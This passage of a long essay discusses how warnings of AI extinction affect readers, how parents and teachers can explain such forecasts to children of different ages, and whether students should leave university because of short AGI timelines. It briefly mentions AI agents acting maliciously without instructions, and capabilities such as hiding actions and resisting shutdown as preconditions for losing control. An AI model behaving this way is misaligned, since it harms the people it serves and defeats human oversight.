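Applying these results to AI forecasts is another extrapolation, but a reader who compulsively looks up p(doom) estimates seems unlikely to stop at a warning. A warning can still give a parent listening to the radio with a child in the car the chance to turn it off. But editors shouldn't assume a warning makes an article safe for vulnerable readers.

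### Whether such rules would silence warnings

Rules for AI forecasts might appeal most to people who want to hear fewer of them. An AI company could tell a worried employee that posting about extinction endangers vulnerable readers. A government that considers the danger a hoax could use the same argument to pressure broadcasters. Both would be restricting speech on a guess, since nobody has shown that AI forecasts cause suicides. Officials in L'Aquila also wanted to keep people calm when they reassured residents shortly before the 2009 earthquake.

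Journalists have raised similar objections to the suicide guidelines. According to Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, journalists in several countries argued that the evidence was too weak to justify changing how they report. RTDNA's *Reporting on Suicide*, guidance from an American association of broadcast journalists, supports careful reporting but notes that less coverage isn't necessarily safer, because communities that don't know about a problem can't organise a response. WHO itself says the risk of harm has to be balanced against the public's "right to know".

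This objection is convincing against rules about whether people may warn or how high a probability they may give, but much weaker against optional advice on wording. One test is whether someone following the rule could still tell a mass audience, "I think there's a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, and my company doesn't have a plan to prevent it." All the borrowed rules would allow this statement, but a ban on numbers or on the word "extinction" would not.

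The most pessimistic speakers would struggle to follow the rule against certainty. Nate Soares and Yudkowsky, for example, believe the title of their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Making them write "may die" would force them to misstate their view, and the evidence about vulnerable readers is far too weak to justify that. They can still tell readers that this is their own judgement, that many researchers disagree, and that people can still choose not to build it.

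The rules would be harder for companies and governments to abuse if mental health specialists and journalists wrote them without AI industry funding. The rules should also cover reassuring claims, since a company that calls its products safe without good evidence can leave people unprotected.

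## How parents and teachers talk with children about AI catastrophe

Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, reports for CNN that Molly Kinder had just dropped her 4-year-old off at school in Washington, DC, one September morning when she saw posts by AI insiders warning of human extinction. Kinder already knew how disruptive AI could be, because she had left the Brookings Institution, a think tank, to start an organisation focused on AI's effects on jobs. But she "immediately reacted to it as a mother" and cleared her schedule.

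The ten years in Evan Hubinger's estimate will end when that child is 14. Parents who take his estimate seriously have to manage their own fear and decide what to tell a child who can't judge it or do anything about it. They can't wait until the child is older, because children hear the news from classmates, phones and the car radio and then ask questions.

### What parents close to AI safety say at home

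Some parents faced this problem well before September. Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston, published the essay *Raising children on the eve of AI* in 2024. *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025) credits it with describing "a new kind of parenting anxiety". Wise begins with "Not a lot" when describing what she and her husband tell their children.

One of Wise's children became interested in human extinction when she learned about the dinosaurs, and used to look out the window for approaching asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI risk, but Wise found that the children couldn't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they had just lived through. They worried more about climate change and pandas losing their habitat, because they had heard more about these problems outside the family. The older ones told their parents they were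 glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

Wise has changed how the family lives more than what she tells the children. They still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they would be no happier at home. But she tries to "live like life might be short", with more hugs and travel, even when a trip means missing school. She doesn't want them to be unprepared if the future turns out to be ordinary. Her compromise is sensible because it does little harm if the forecasts are wrong. A child who misses a week of school for a family trip can catch up, and will have enjoyed the trip either way.

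The panda example suggests that children fear what they hear about often, regardless of what their parents consider most dangerous. It comes from only one family, but if that family is typical, saying little about AI may have worked in 2024 partly because nobody else was telling the children about it. After Jacob Coxon's thread, parents could no longer count on their children not hearing about it from others.

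Other parents who commented on *Raising children on the eve of AI* were less settled. One, with a three-month-old daughter, considered it an open question how to protect a child's wellbeing while honestly telling her that extinction is probably near. Another commenter thought parents should tell children about the dangers ahead, because children love scary stories. But most children know that a fairy tale isn't real and that it will end, and they can't take the same comfort when they hear that scientists expect AI to kill everyone.

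### Why advice on chatbots doesn't answer the question

Most published advice for parents on AI deals with chatbots. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) cites a finding by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that nearly two-thirds of tweens use AI at least once a month. About 47% of children aged 9 to 12 said a parent or guardian had never talked to them about AI safety. "AI safety" here means using the products safely, so the figure doesn't measure how many families have discussed extinction.

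A psychologist writing for ParentMap says "Yes", parents should fear AI, and cites the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but then sets the "doomsday scenarios" aside to discuss what children are doing with chatbots in their bedrooms. Brad Littlejohn, a policy adviser, gave The Gospel Coalition a reason to set them aside, saying that people should worry only about things they can do something about. He had earlier listed seven concerns about AI, including an existential one, but told parents to concentrate on education, emotions and employment.

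Littlejohn's rule is a good guide to when a parent should worry, but it doesn't help when a child asks about extinction. It also suits the child better than the parent, because a nine-year-old can do nothing about superintelligence, whereas an adult can vote and write to a legislator.

A young child may not know what AI is. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *I’m an A.I. developer. Here’s how I’m raising my son* (2025), a developer describes how his four-year-old walked into his office, saw an AI-generated avatar on the screen and asked who the man was. An older child who asks whether AI is dangerous might mean a chatbot, a robot in a film or the end of the world, and parents need to find out which before they answer.

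### What a parent owes a child

Children deserve truthful answers. They take almost everything they know on trust, and a parent who lies to them about something this important risks losing that trust. The child will also probably find out. Bernard and McNall (2026), in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, argue that a child who hears "Don't worry about it" learns that it isn't safe to bring the worry to that adult again.

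Children also have a claim to grow up without fears they can do nothing about. Adults may want to know about a danger they can't avert so that they can decide how to spend their time, but a six-year-old makes few such decisions.

This second claim becomes stronger if the forecasts are right. Wise thinks even another 5, 10 or 20 years would be very worthwhile for her children. A six-year-old who spends one year in dread loses a seventy-fifth of her remaining life if she lives to 81, but a tenth of it if she has only ten years left. So a parent who expects catastrophe soon has a stronger reason to protect the years before it.

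Parents usually know their child best, so they should generally decide what the child hears about AI catastrophe. But they hold that right for the child's benefit. A parent shouldn't describe the end of the world to a child because the parent needs someone to talk to or wants to recruit the child to a campaign. A parent also shouldn't dodge a question only because it is awkward. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has not ratified, similarly gives children a right to seek and receive information and calls for parents to guide them in line with their "evolving capacities". Parents may reasonably decide what a six-year-old hears, but they have much less right to decide for a sixteen-year-old.

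### Answering a question and raising the subject

A child's claim to the truth and her claim to be spared useless fear conflict less often than they seem to, because the first applies mainly when she asks and the second mainly limits what adults bring up unprompted. A parent can respect both by not raising extinction with a young child but answering her questions truthfully.

Silence is harder to justify when a child has plainly heard something but hasn't asked about it. In the Swedish survey of bereaved parents, those who had sensed that their child knew he or she was dying were the most likely to regret not talking about it, though a healthy child who has seen a headline is in a very different position. A parent can bring up AI without mentioning the forecast by asking, "Are people at school talking about AI?" If the child shows no interest, the parent has found that out without frightening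 them.

Parents of teenagers should usually start the conversation. A sixteen-year-old with a phone has almost certainly seen the forecasts, and may take a parent's silence to mean that the parent doesn't know about them, doesn't care or can't face them.

### What children understand about death and chance

Developmental psychologists often divide an understanding of death into three ideas: the dead don't come back, their bodies no longer work, and every living thing dies eventually. Mark Speece and Sandor Brent reviewed the research in 1984 and concluded that most children grasp all three between the ages of five and seven. A four-year-old who asks whether AI will kill everyone might therefore expect the dead to come back, while a six-year-old may fully understand what it would mean.

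Young children can find it hard to compare chances. Suppose a child wants a red sweet and must draw one from either of two bags without looking. One bag holds ten sweets, three of them red, and the other holds four, two of them red. The second bag offers a better chance of a red sweet (50% against 30%), but younger children often choose the first because it has more red sweets. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, who did the classic experiments on chance, thought children could reliably compare such proportions only from about eleven or twelve. Later researchers found that much younger children do well on simpler versions of the task.

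Young children confuse the unlikely with the impossible. In 2007 Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey reported that four-year-olds tended to say strange but possible events, such as finding an alligator under the bed, could not happen. Older children made this mistake less often.

A six-year-old can understand that AI might kill everyone but can't make much of "a 10% chance". She may take it to mean that it can't happen or that it will, and a frightened child seems more likely to think it will. An eleven-year-old can usually follow the number with some help. By about sixteen, according to research by Laurence Steinberg and his colleagues, teenagers reason roughly as well as adults when calm, but still less well when upset.

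None of these experiments tested how children respond to the idea that everyone might die. Age is also only a rough guide, since some eight-year-olds worry about asteroids and some fifteen-year-olds don't want to talk with their parents.

### "Will AI kill us?" at six

A parent could tell a six-year-old: "The AI we have now can't do that. Some grown-ups worry about much cleverer AI that people might build later, and lots of them are working to make it safe. You don't have to fix it. Did you see something that scared you?"

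The first sentence is well supported. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. But Axios also notes that some AI agents have already acted maliciously without instructions, so a parent should check from time to time whether the sentence is still true.

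The second sentence is true, but it describes an effort and leaves out how well it is going. An adult could fairly complain about that omission, but a six-year-old can't do much with the missing information, and a parent could comfortably explain the choice to her when she is eighteen.

She may then ask, "But will it kill us later?" The truthful answer depends on what the parent believes. Someone who accepts a 10% risk over ten years, and spreads it evenly, would expect a risk of about 12% over the twelve years until she turns 18 (1 − 0.9^1.2). That parent can honestly tell her that she will probably grow up. A parent who puts the risk over the same twelve years at 80% can't:

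| What the parent says | Parent who thinks the risk is 1% | Parent who thinks it is 12% | Parent who thinks it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI we have now can't do that" | True | True | True |
| "I think you'll grow up" | True | True | A lie |
| "That will never happen" | An exaggeration | False | A lie |

Even the most pessimistic parent can truthfully tell a child, "Nobody knows what will happen, and I'm going to look after you."

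Parents can also mention good things that AI might do, as Karnal and Kreiter urge in their TIME essay. But if a child asks about dying and the parent responds by talking about how AI could improve medicine, the child will probably notice that the parent didn't answer the question.

### At eleven

Bernard and McNall suggest first asking a child, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?" They say the real fear is often smaller and more specific than the news. For example, an eleven-year-old who does homework with ChatGPT may be afraid that ChatGPT itself wants to hurt her. Her parent can tell her that it doesn't seem to, since Axios reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world.

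If a child has heard about the forecasts, a parent could say, "Someone who builds AI thinks there's at least a one-in-ten chance that it will kill everyone in the next ten years. Other experts think the chance is much smaller, and some think the whole idea is silly. Nobody can measure the chance. I think we'll probably be OK, but I want the government to make the companies be careful."

Hubinger's post makes the first sentence true. The second rests on the surveys of researchers and on critics such as Hamiel. The third comes from Hinton, who told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", although he gives an estimate himself. The last sentence is true only if the parent believes it, and a parent can truthfully add "and I've written to our senator" only after doing so.

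Bernard and McNall doubt that a 10-year-old has enough context to distinguish a disagreement within the AI industry from the end of the world. They cite no study, and they may underrate 10-year-olds, who often see adults disagree. A child may well need help understanding a 10% chance of catastrophe, though. A parent could put nine white marbles and one black marble in a bag and explain that the forecast is like the chance of drawing the black one.

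The child also needs to know that a marble is drawn only once in ten years. If she imagines a draw every night, she will think humanity has only a 4% chance of lasting a month (0.9^30). A child could easily make that mistake, and her parent might never find out unless they ask her to explain the forecast back.

### At sixteen

A sixteen-year-old can read Coxon's thread, so a parent who softens the forecast will probably be caught. The parent could say: "The head of alignment science at Anthropic thinks there's more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something about as bad at 5%, with no deadline. These are people's judgements, and they could be badly wrong. I can't tell who's right, but it worries me enough that I want stricter laws. What do you make of it?"

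Each figure in the reply comes with the event and time span it covers, or a warning that none was specified. For most parents, "I can't tell who's right" is the most important true sentence in the reply. A teenager who has watched confident strangers argue online may find that admission a relief, though some would rather hear a firm opinion. Parents who have one should share it. A parent who thinks the risk is 80% can say, "I'm much more worried than most researchers," so that the teenager learns both the parent's view and how unusual it is.

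The closing question matters because a sixteen-year-old may know more about AI than the parent does. Asking it also treats the teenager as someone with a say. Sixteen-year-olds can join a campaign or write to a legislator, and can vote in about two years, so the argument that a warning is useless to them mostly no longer applies.

A parent can admit to being frightened, as long as the teenager doesn't have to comfort the parent. Saying "It scares me sometimes, and I talk to your aunt about it" shows the teenager that another adult is providing that comfort.

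### What teachers can say

The same question is harder for a teacher, who represents a school and is talking to other people's children about something on which experts and families disagree. The teacher can't know what each pupil has heard at home, or be there if one of them can't sleep that night. An answer to one child also reaches the whole class. If a frank account of the forecasts would badly frighten one child in 25, a parent talking to one child has a 4% chance of doing so, but a teacher talking to 25 pupils has a 64% chance of badly frightening at least one (1 − 0.96^25).

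Schools began thinking about this within two weeks of Coxon's thread. Klein (2026), in *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?*, reported for Education Week on 22 September that panic-inducing headlines might prompt schools to pause and review AI tools more carefully. Schools have good reasons to review the software they give children, but a review doesn't help a teacher answer a pupil who asks whether everyone is going to die. If a school withdraws its AI tools without explanation in the week such headlines appear, some pupils may conclude that the headlines are right.

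Bernard and McNall offer teachers more direct help. They suggest asking what the pupil has heard, helping the pupil name the feeling, giving a short answer suited to the child's age, and promising to keep talking. They claim that naming a feeling calms a child faster than reassurance alone, but they don't cite evidence for this, and McNall founded a company that provides such programmes to schools. Most of the advice would be reasonable even if the claim were wrong, because a teacher who first asks what the pupil has heard is less likely to misjudge what the pupil wants to know.

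Their sample answer is less reliable. They suggest telling pupils that very clever people share the worry, and that this is "exactly why they're slowing down and adding more safety checks". Very clever people do share the worry, and Anthropic had promised to bring in outside evaluators. But in September the heads of several AI companies had only called for a slower pace, and Coxon complained that worried people raced ahead anyway. A pupil who later reads his thread could reasonably feel that the teacher had misled her, which is the loss of trust that Bernard and McNall want to prevent.

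A teacher could fix the answer with a small change, saying instead, "Some very smart people are worried too. Some of them say companies should slow down and do more safety checks, and people are arguing about how to do that." This is a little less comforting, but the teacher could defend it to any parent.

Teachers should usually keep their own estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe to themselves. Pupils may take it for the school's view, and few teachers have special knowledge of the odds. A parent who says "I think we'll probably be OK" is sharing a family's outlook, but a teacher who says that, or the opposite, may be contradicting pupils' parents. If a pupil presses, the teacher can say, "I'm not an expert on this, and the experts don't agree."

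Older pupils can study disagreements about AI. A mathematics class could work out why the mean and the median in the AI Impacts survey differ so much, and a civics class could debate whether governments should limit AI development. In England, the law requires schools to present opposing views on political issues in a balanced way. This requirement would cover the debate about limits, but it doesn't oblige teachers to present researchers as evenly split on the risk.

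A teacher who has had a difficult conversation with one pupil should tell the parents what the child asked and what answer the child got. The parents can then continue the conversation at home and say things a teacher can't, such as "I'm going to look after you."

Some pupils will ask why they have to use AI in class if it might kill everyone. The teacher can explain that the experts mainly fear much more powerful systems that nobody has built yet, but that the companies behind the classroom tools are trying to build them. A pupil can understand this and still object to using those companies' products, and the school should be ready to discuss that objection with her.

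## Advising young people to change their plans because AI may come soon

Unlike a nine-year-old, a nineteen-year-old who hears a grim AI forecast may have to choose a course, sign for a loan or answer a job offer that month. Some advisers tell students to change their plans because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost all mental work, within a few years. Some of these advisers expect AGI to kill everyone and others expect it to make everyone rich, but some in each group have recommended leaving university.

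### What students are hearing

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told a podcast in November 2026 that promising students should "drop out of university and join the labs now", according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. He said that people he had hired who left before their final year had done exceptionally well. Brown has a doctorate, but he earned it before the AI boom. In August, Sam Altman had told interns that four years of college was too long and that two had been right for him, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026).

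Both men are judging from successes. Of the people who left, Brown sees the ones OpenAI wanted to hire and hears much less about the ones who found no work.

Other advice is less drastic. According to *Planning a career in the age of A(G)I*, Luke Drago, who writes about the economics of AI, wants students to pass up traditional prestigious careers. In *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era*, Krishnamurthi (2026) advises students to stay in college and graduate "as close to middle-aged as possible" in how they think. AI tools work best for people who already know enough to notice when something is wrong, and gaining that knowledge takes years of practice.

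Not everyone who fears extinction from AI recommends upheaval. Mowshowitz (2023) considers it very likely that AGI would wipe out everything of value if people built it reasonably soon. Yet in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he tells readers to save for retirement, to have children if they want them, and to avoid large debts other than a mortgage. He argues that a normal future could still happen, and that people who aren't ready for one will feel the stress long before it arrives. Someone who takes out a loan due in 2033 will still have to repay it if 2033 is an ordinary year. He would bring a few treasured plans forward, but he thinks living as if there were no future feels empty within a year.

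### The students who left

In August 2025 Forbes reported that students at Harvard and MIT were leaving because of AGI. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, worried that she "might not be alive to graduate". She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to go back, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. *No Fate But What We Make* reports that Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, where he works on preventing AI systems from deceiving people.

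The "wave" of departures described in that blog post was small. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate estimates that about ten students in Boston, which has well over 100,000, had left college or taken leave over three years. When friends asked whether to leave, the graduate always replied, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate thought a full-time job in AI safety was a good reason, but studying alone while looking for work was not, because a student can keep applying for jobs without leaving a gap on their CV.

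Nikola Jurković, a former member of Harvard's AI safety club, explained to Forbes the reasoning for leaving college. He said that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college takes one year away from a short career. He is right that college would use up part of that career, but a student also needs to know how likely such automation is and what they would lose by leaving if it doesn't happen.

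### A break-even calculation

Suppose Maya is halfway through a four-year degree. If she leaves, she can start a job that pays $50,000 a year. If she stays, she pays $20,000 a year for two years and then earns $70,000 a year. On the short timeline, AI takes over almost all paid work in five years. On the long timeline it doesn't, and she can work until she retires in 42 years. The numbers are invented and leave out pay rises and interest.

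| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 5 × $50,000 = $250,000 | 42 × $50,000 = $2,100,000 |
| Finish the degree | 3 × $70,000 − $40,000 = $170,000 | 40 × $70,000 − $40,000 = $2,760,000 |
| Better choice | Leaving, by $80,000 | Finishing, by $660,000 |

If p is the probability of the short timeline, leaving wins on average when:

**p × $80,000 > (1 − p) × $660,000**

This is true only when p is above 660 ÷ 740, or about 89%. Few forecasters are that sure. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance that AI transforms the world within five years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading believer in short timelines, gives only a 50% chance that AI will equal top experts at virtually all mental tasks by 2030. He also gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

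The answer depends heavily on Maya's circumstances, though. Each row here changes one assumption and keeps the others:

| Change | Leaving gains (short timeline) | Leaving loses (long timeline) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | $660,000 | 89% |
| She has no job lined up and spends a year looking | $30,000 | $710,000 | 96% |
| She discounts future money by 5% a year | $81,000 | $181,000 | 69% |
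| Her university lets her return after five years, and she does | $80,000 | $100,000 | 56% |
| Graduates earn only $55,000 | $125,000 | $60,000 | 32% |

The right to return makes an enormous difference, so Maya should ask for a leave of absence before she considers withdrawing. How much a degree would raise her pay matters even more. If it adds only $5,000 a year, as in the last row, leaving makes sense at a probability that many forecasters' estimates already exceed.

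Measuring in dollars also overstates what Maya gains on the short timeline. An extra $80,000 won't help her if AI kills everyone. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues in an interview for the charity that if there is no catastrophe, people will probably be so much richer that their material needs will be met anyway. His interviewer doubted that everyone would share in the wealth. If Todd is right, money earned before AGI hardly matters in either case, and Maya should care more about how she wants to spend the next five years. She might want to be at college with her friends, or she might hate the lectures.

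### Plans that do well under both timelines

One university freshman writes in *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* that 2031 could be so different from today that most attempts at planning are incoherent. But Maya doesn't need to know what 2031 will be like if she can find a plan that works reasonably well whether or not AI comes soon.

Maya could also finish her degree while working a part-time job that pays $15,000 a year until she graduates. She would then have $200,000 on the short timeline and $2,790,000 on the long one, both more than if she only finished the degree. She would now have to be 93% sure of the short timeline for leaving to pay better. The Harvard graduate, an international student who needed a degree to stay in the United States, did something similar by designing a major with few time-consuming requirements, which freed hundreds of hours for AI safety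 research.

Saving for retirement also makes sense whether or not AI comes soon. Mowshowitz points out that Americans can empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax, so a saver who becomes convinced that the end is near can still spend the money. Someone who puts off saving loses years of growth. If a 22-year-old saves $300 a month for ten years and the money grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $250,000 when she is 67. If she starts at 32 instead, she will need to save roughly an extra $230 a month for 35 years to catch up.

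A compromise isn't always the best choice. A student with a rare job offer may lose it by asking for two more years, and some plans, such as becoming a surgeon, are worthless if only half completed. Ord wants people who work on AI risk to hedge as a group, with some preparing for AI to come early and others for it to come late. A group can do that easily, but each member still has to pick a career. An adviser thinking about the group's needs may therefore recommend a gamble that is bad for the student.

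Long projects can also be worth the risk of finishing too late. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI transforms the world before then, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so he was wrong to think there was no time to write another. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI.

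The same reasoning applies to a student whose main aim is to reduce the danger. Todd estimates that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 to 100 times as useful as a new graduate. If they are 10 times as useful, building influence first is better than acting now unless there is more than a 90% chance that the influence will come too late. Early work may be worth more because few people are doing it. If it is worth three times as much, the threshold falls to 70%.

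Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd, reports that some leading researchers see a 60% chance that AI starts to automate AI research by the end of 2028. Todd takes short timelines seriously but still advises most young people to plan for a somewhat later date, partly because a student who has just started college can do little about AGI that arrives in 2029. He thinks people with established careers can concentrate on the short timeline because they have less to gain by waiting.

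### How earlier advice has aged

People have planned around the end of the world before. Nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, were famous for not paying into their retirement accounts, expecting a war that didn't come. Mowshowitz thinks their choice may not have been crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. He is more critical of a more recent group. Cate Hall has publicly admitted that she was very wrong during an earlier wave of doom predictions, and another observer reported dozens of similar cases. Mowshowitz saw some of this himself and thinks these people mostly picked up their beliefs from one another.

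Predictions about particular jobs have also been unreliable. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Todd reports that there are now more radiologists than before and that they earn around $500,000 a year in the United States. They spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so Hinton's advice could have been bad even if he was right about the scans. A medical student who followed it would have missed a well-paid career.

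Advice to take AI seriously has held up much better. Todd's charity urged readers to work on AI in about 2016, when many experts thought AGI was at least 30 years away. He says that those who did are often in senior positions now, and he almost wishes he had joined them. He is more likely to know the ones who succeeded, but forecasters have also come to expect AGI much sooner. Over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5.

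It is too early to judge newer predictions. Blair's class at MIT is due to graduate in 2027. In early 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs was once 2027. He has since moved it later, while Ege Erdil, a more sceptical forecaster, has moved his earlier.

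A student's own view can change just as much. The Harvard graduate started college expecting AGI in 20 years, by the final year expected it in 3, and now expects it in 5. The graduate avoided demanding courses to save time and regrets missing some advanced statistics that would have been useful at work. Students can change their minds about AI more than once during a degree, which is a good reason to avoid choices that make sense under only one forecast.

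### What an adviser owes a student

If Maya puts the chance of the short timeline at 20%, leaving costs her $512,000 on average (0.8 × $660,000 − 0.2 × $80,000), while the person who advised her to leave loses nothing. Advisers can easily forget this, particularly if they already have the degree, savings or children they are telling someone else to do without.

Some advisers also benefit if students follow their advice. Brown's employer hires the students he wants to leave university. OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic are backing a new San Francisco academy founded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Open Magazine's *A College Alternative, a Call for AI Rules* (2026) describes the academy as an alternative to college. Professors who tell students to stay also have an interest, since tuition fees partly fund universities. Any of these advisers may be giving honest advice, but they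 should mention what they stand to gain.

Young people may also rely on an adviser more than the adviser realises. In *Question about my academic situation* (2025), a 21-year-old from Sweden asks whether to start a degree. The student's plan is based on an 80,000 Hours article, from which the student concludes that people will know by some point between 2028 and 2032 whether AGI is coming soon. The people who wrote the article had never met the student and couldn't know how much the student would rely on it.

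Mowshowitz tells readers not to adopt his view, or anyone else's, and to work out their own before making a major decision. That's good advice, but a nineteen-year-old can't easily judge between Amodei and his critics, so many will copy someone anyway. An adviser can help more by using the student's real numbers to calculate whether changing plans makes sense, first with the adviser's own probability that AI will come soon and then with a sceptic's. If the answer is the same at 10% and at 50%, the student doesn't need to decide whom to believe.

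An adviser should be more certain before recommending a choice that is harder for a student to undo. A leave of absence with a guaranteed place is fairly safe. Withdrawing while on a student visa may not be, because the student might have to leave the country.

Whether to have children is the hardest decision to advise on, because nobody can undo having a child and someone who waits too long may be unable to have one. Mowshowitz tells nearly everyone who asks to have children, because he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. Many people share that preference, but some wouldn't want a child to face the future they expect, and his preference isn't a reason for them to have one. An adviser can explain the forecasts and how fertility declines with age, but should leave the decision to the couple.

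Advice given to thousands of students affects other people too. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as labs draw professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. One student's departure doesn't affect that risk, but an adviser with a large audience should consider it.

Brown could meet most of these duties in a few sentences: "If a lab has offered you a job and your university will keep your place, I'd take it. I expect very fast progress over the next two years, though plenty of experts don't. If I'm wrong, you'll be the one without a degree. I also work for a company that wants to hire you."

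### Carrying on as normal is also a bet

Someone who tells Maya, a student, to finish her degree is betting that graduates will keep earning more than non-graduates for decades. If she borrows $40,000 for a degree that turns out to be useless, she bears the loss. Ord compares people who ignore the possibility that AI will come soon to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

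The bet already seems riskier than it was. Thompson (2026), in *Why Harvard's Dean 'Encourages' Students to Use AI*, notes that the extra pay American graduates earn has stopped growing and may have fallen, while unemployment among young graduates seems to be rising. TechSpot reports that tech internships have dropped by 30% since 2023. That year Mowshowitz recommended learning to code, reasoning that if AI ended the demand for coders, people would have much bigger worries. But entry-level jobs can become scarce while new graduates still have rent and loans to pay, which is already a serious worry.

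Evidence that a degree is losing value doesn't show that dropping out is better, because dropouts have to find jobs in the same market. In March 2025, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 asked for advice in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI* after seeing a 48% chance of AGI before 2028 on a prediction site. One commenter strongly discouraged dropping out without an excellent alternative, and suspected that employers may rely more on degrees as AI improves. Todd wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because the pay gap is still large. But he thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for someone already torn between that and college.

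If Maya stays, she can still leave next term should a good offer arrive or the evidence change, but if she leaves now, her university may not take her back. That is a reason to stay while she is unsure, and it doesn't depend on any forecast, though each extra term takes money and time. An adviser who recommends staying should also tell her what would change the advice, such as graduates' starting pay in her subject falling close to what she could earn without the degree.

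## Using catastrophe to recruit students into AI safety work

An adviser ought to start from what a student needs, whereas a recruiter starts from what a cause needs and looks for students who can supply it. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm, recruiters often tell students that everyone may die unless more people help. They may be right, but this message can strongly influence a nineteen-year-old who wants her life to matter.

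### How students enter the field

Many students enter AI safety through a university group that meets to discuss papers on AI risk. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named such groups as an influence on their careers more often than anything else. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group, so the initiative looks for students who could start groups at the rest. It asks supporters to refer possible founders and to "have a low bar". It says talented students quite often go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months.

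Kairos, a nonprofit that supports student groups and runs training programmes, funds the initiative. In its funding announcement, Kairos (2026) reports a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Kairos used to support 15 group organisers a semester and now supports more than 100. Its research programme, SPAR, which matches beginners with mentors, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people.

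Students can also take a course from BlueDot Impact, which has more than 10,000 alumni and offers courses that take 25 to 40 hours. In *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot Impact says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", and its staff look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers. People who want to go further can apply to a bootcamp, such as those ML4Good (2026) runs for about 20 people at a time, or to a research fellowship such as MATS. The careers charity 80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI first on its list of the world's problems and offers free one-to-one calls.

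### The case for recruiting

Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated in October that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. That is very few if Evan Hubinger is right about the odds of catastrophe. Banks and consultancies also recruit on campus, with far more money, and hardly anyone thinks causes should leave student recruitment to them.

Recruiters are also entitled to tell students why they think the work matters. A recruiter who fears extinction but talks only about interesting research problems is softening the message in the way Nate Soares objects to, and students would join without knowing what the work is for. Many students are already worried when they arrive. Kairos says that a lot of recent applicants cite the Hugging Face attack as the reason for their interest, and an organiser can at least offer them something to do.

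### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which its author revised this March, describes three main accounts:

- A manipulator bypasses people's reasoning, for example by influencing them in ways they don't notice.
- A manipulator tricks people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger.
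- A manipulator puts pressure on people that falls short of force, such as nagging them or threatening to withdraw a friendship.

None of these covers every case of manipulation, since peer pressure needn't involve a trick and its targets usually notice it. But most philosophers think manipulation needs a justification even when it benefits the person, and medical ethicists widely hold that it undermines consent. Frightening people is not manipulative in itself. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body don't seem manipulative, even when the viewer learns nothing new from them.

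Most AI safety organisers believe what they tell students. On Claudia Mills's account, this would mean they aren't manipulating anyone, because manipulators offer reasons they know are bad. Michael Klenk takes the stricter view that people manipulate others when they don't care whether their method shows the other person good reasons. An organiser who is convinced of the danger could still do this if he cared only about whether the student signs up. Critics of campus groups have described something closer to Klenk's kind of manipulation than to Mills's.

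### Fear and hidden disagreement

An organiser who opens a recruitment evening by talking about human extinction is persuading honestly if he believes the forecast, explains the basis for it and gives students time to think. Handing out application forms an hour later, while they are still frightened, is harder to defend. If he sent the forms the following week, he would lose some members, but probably those who would have joined mainly out of fear.

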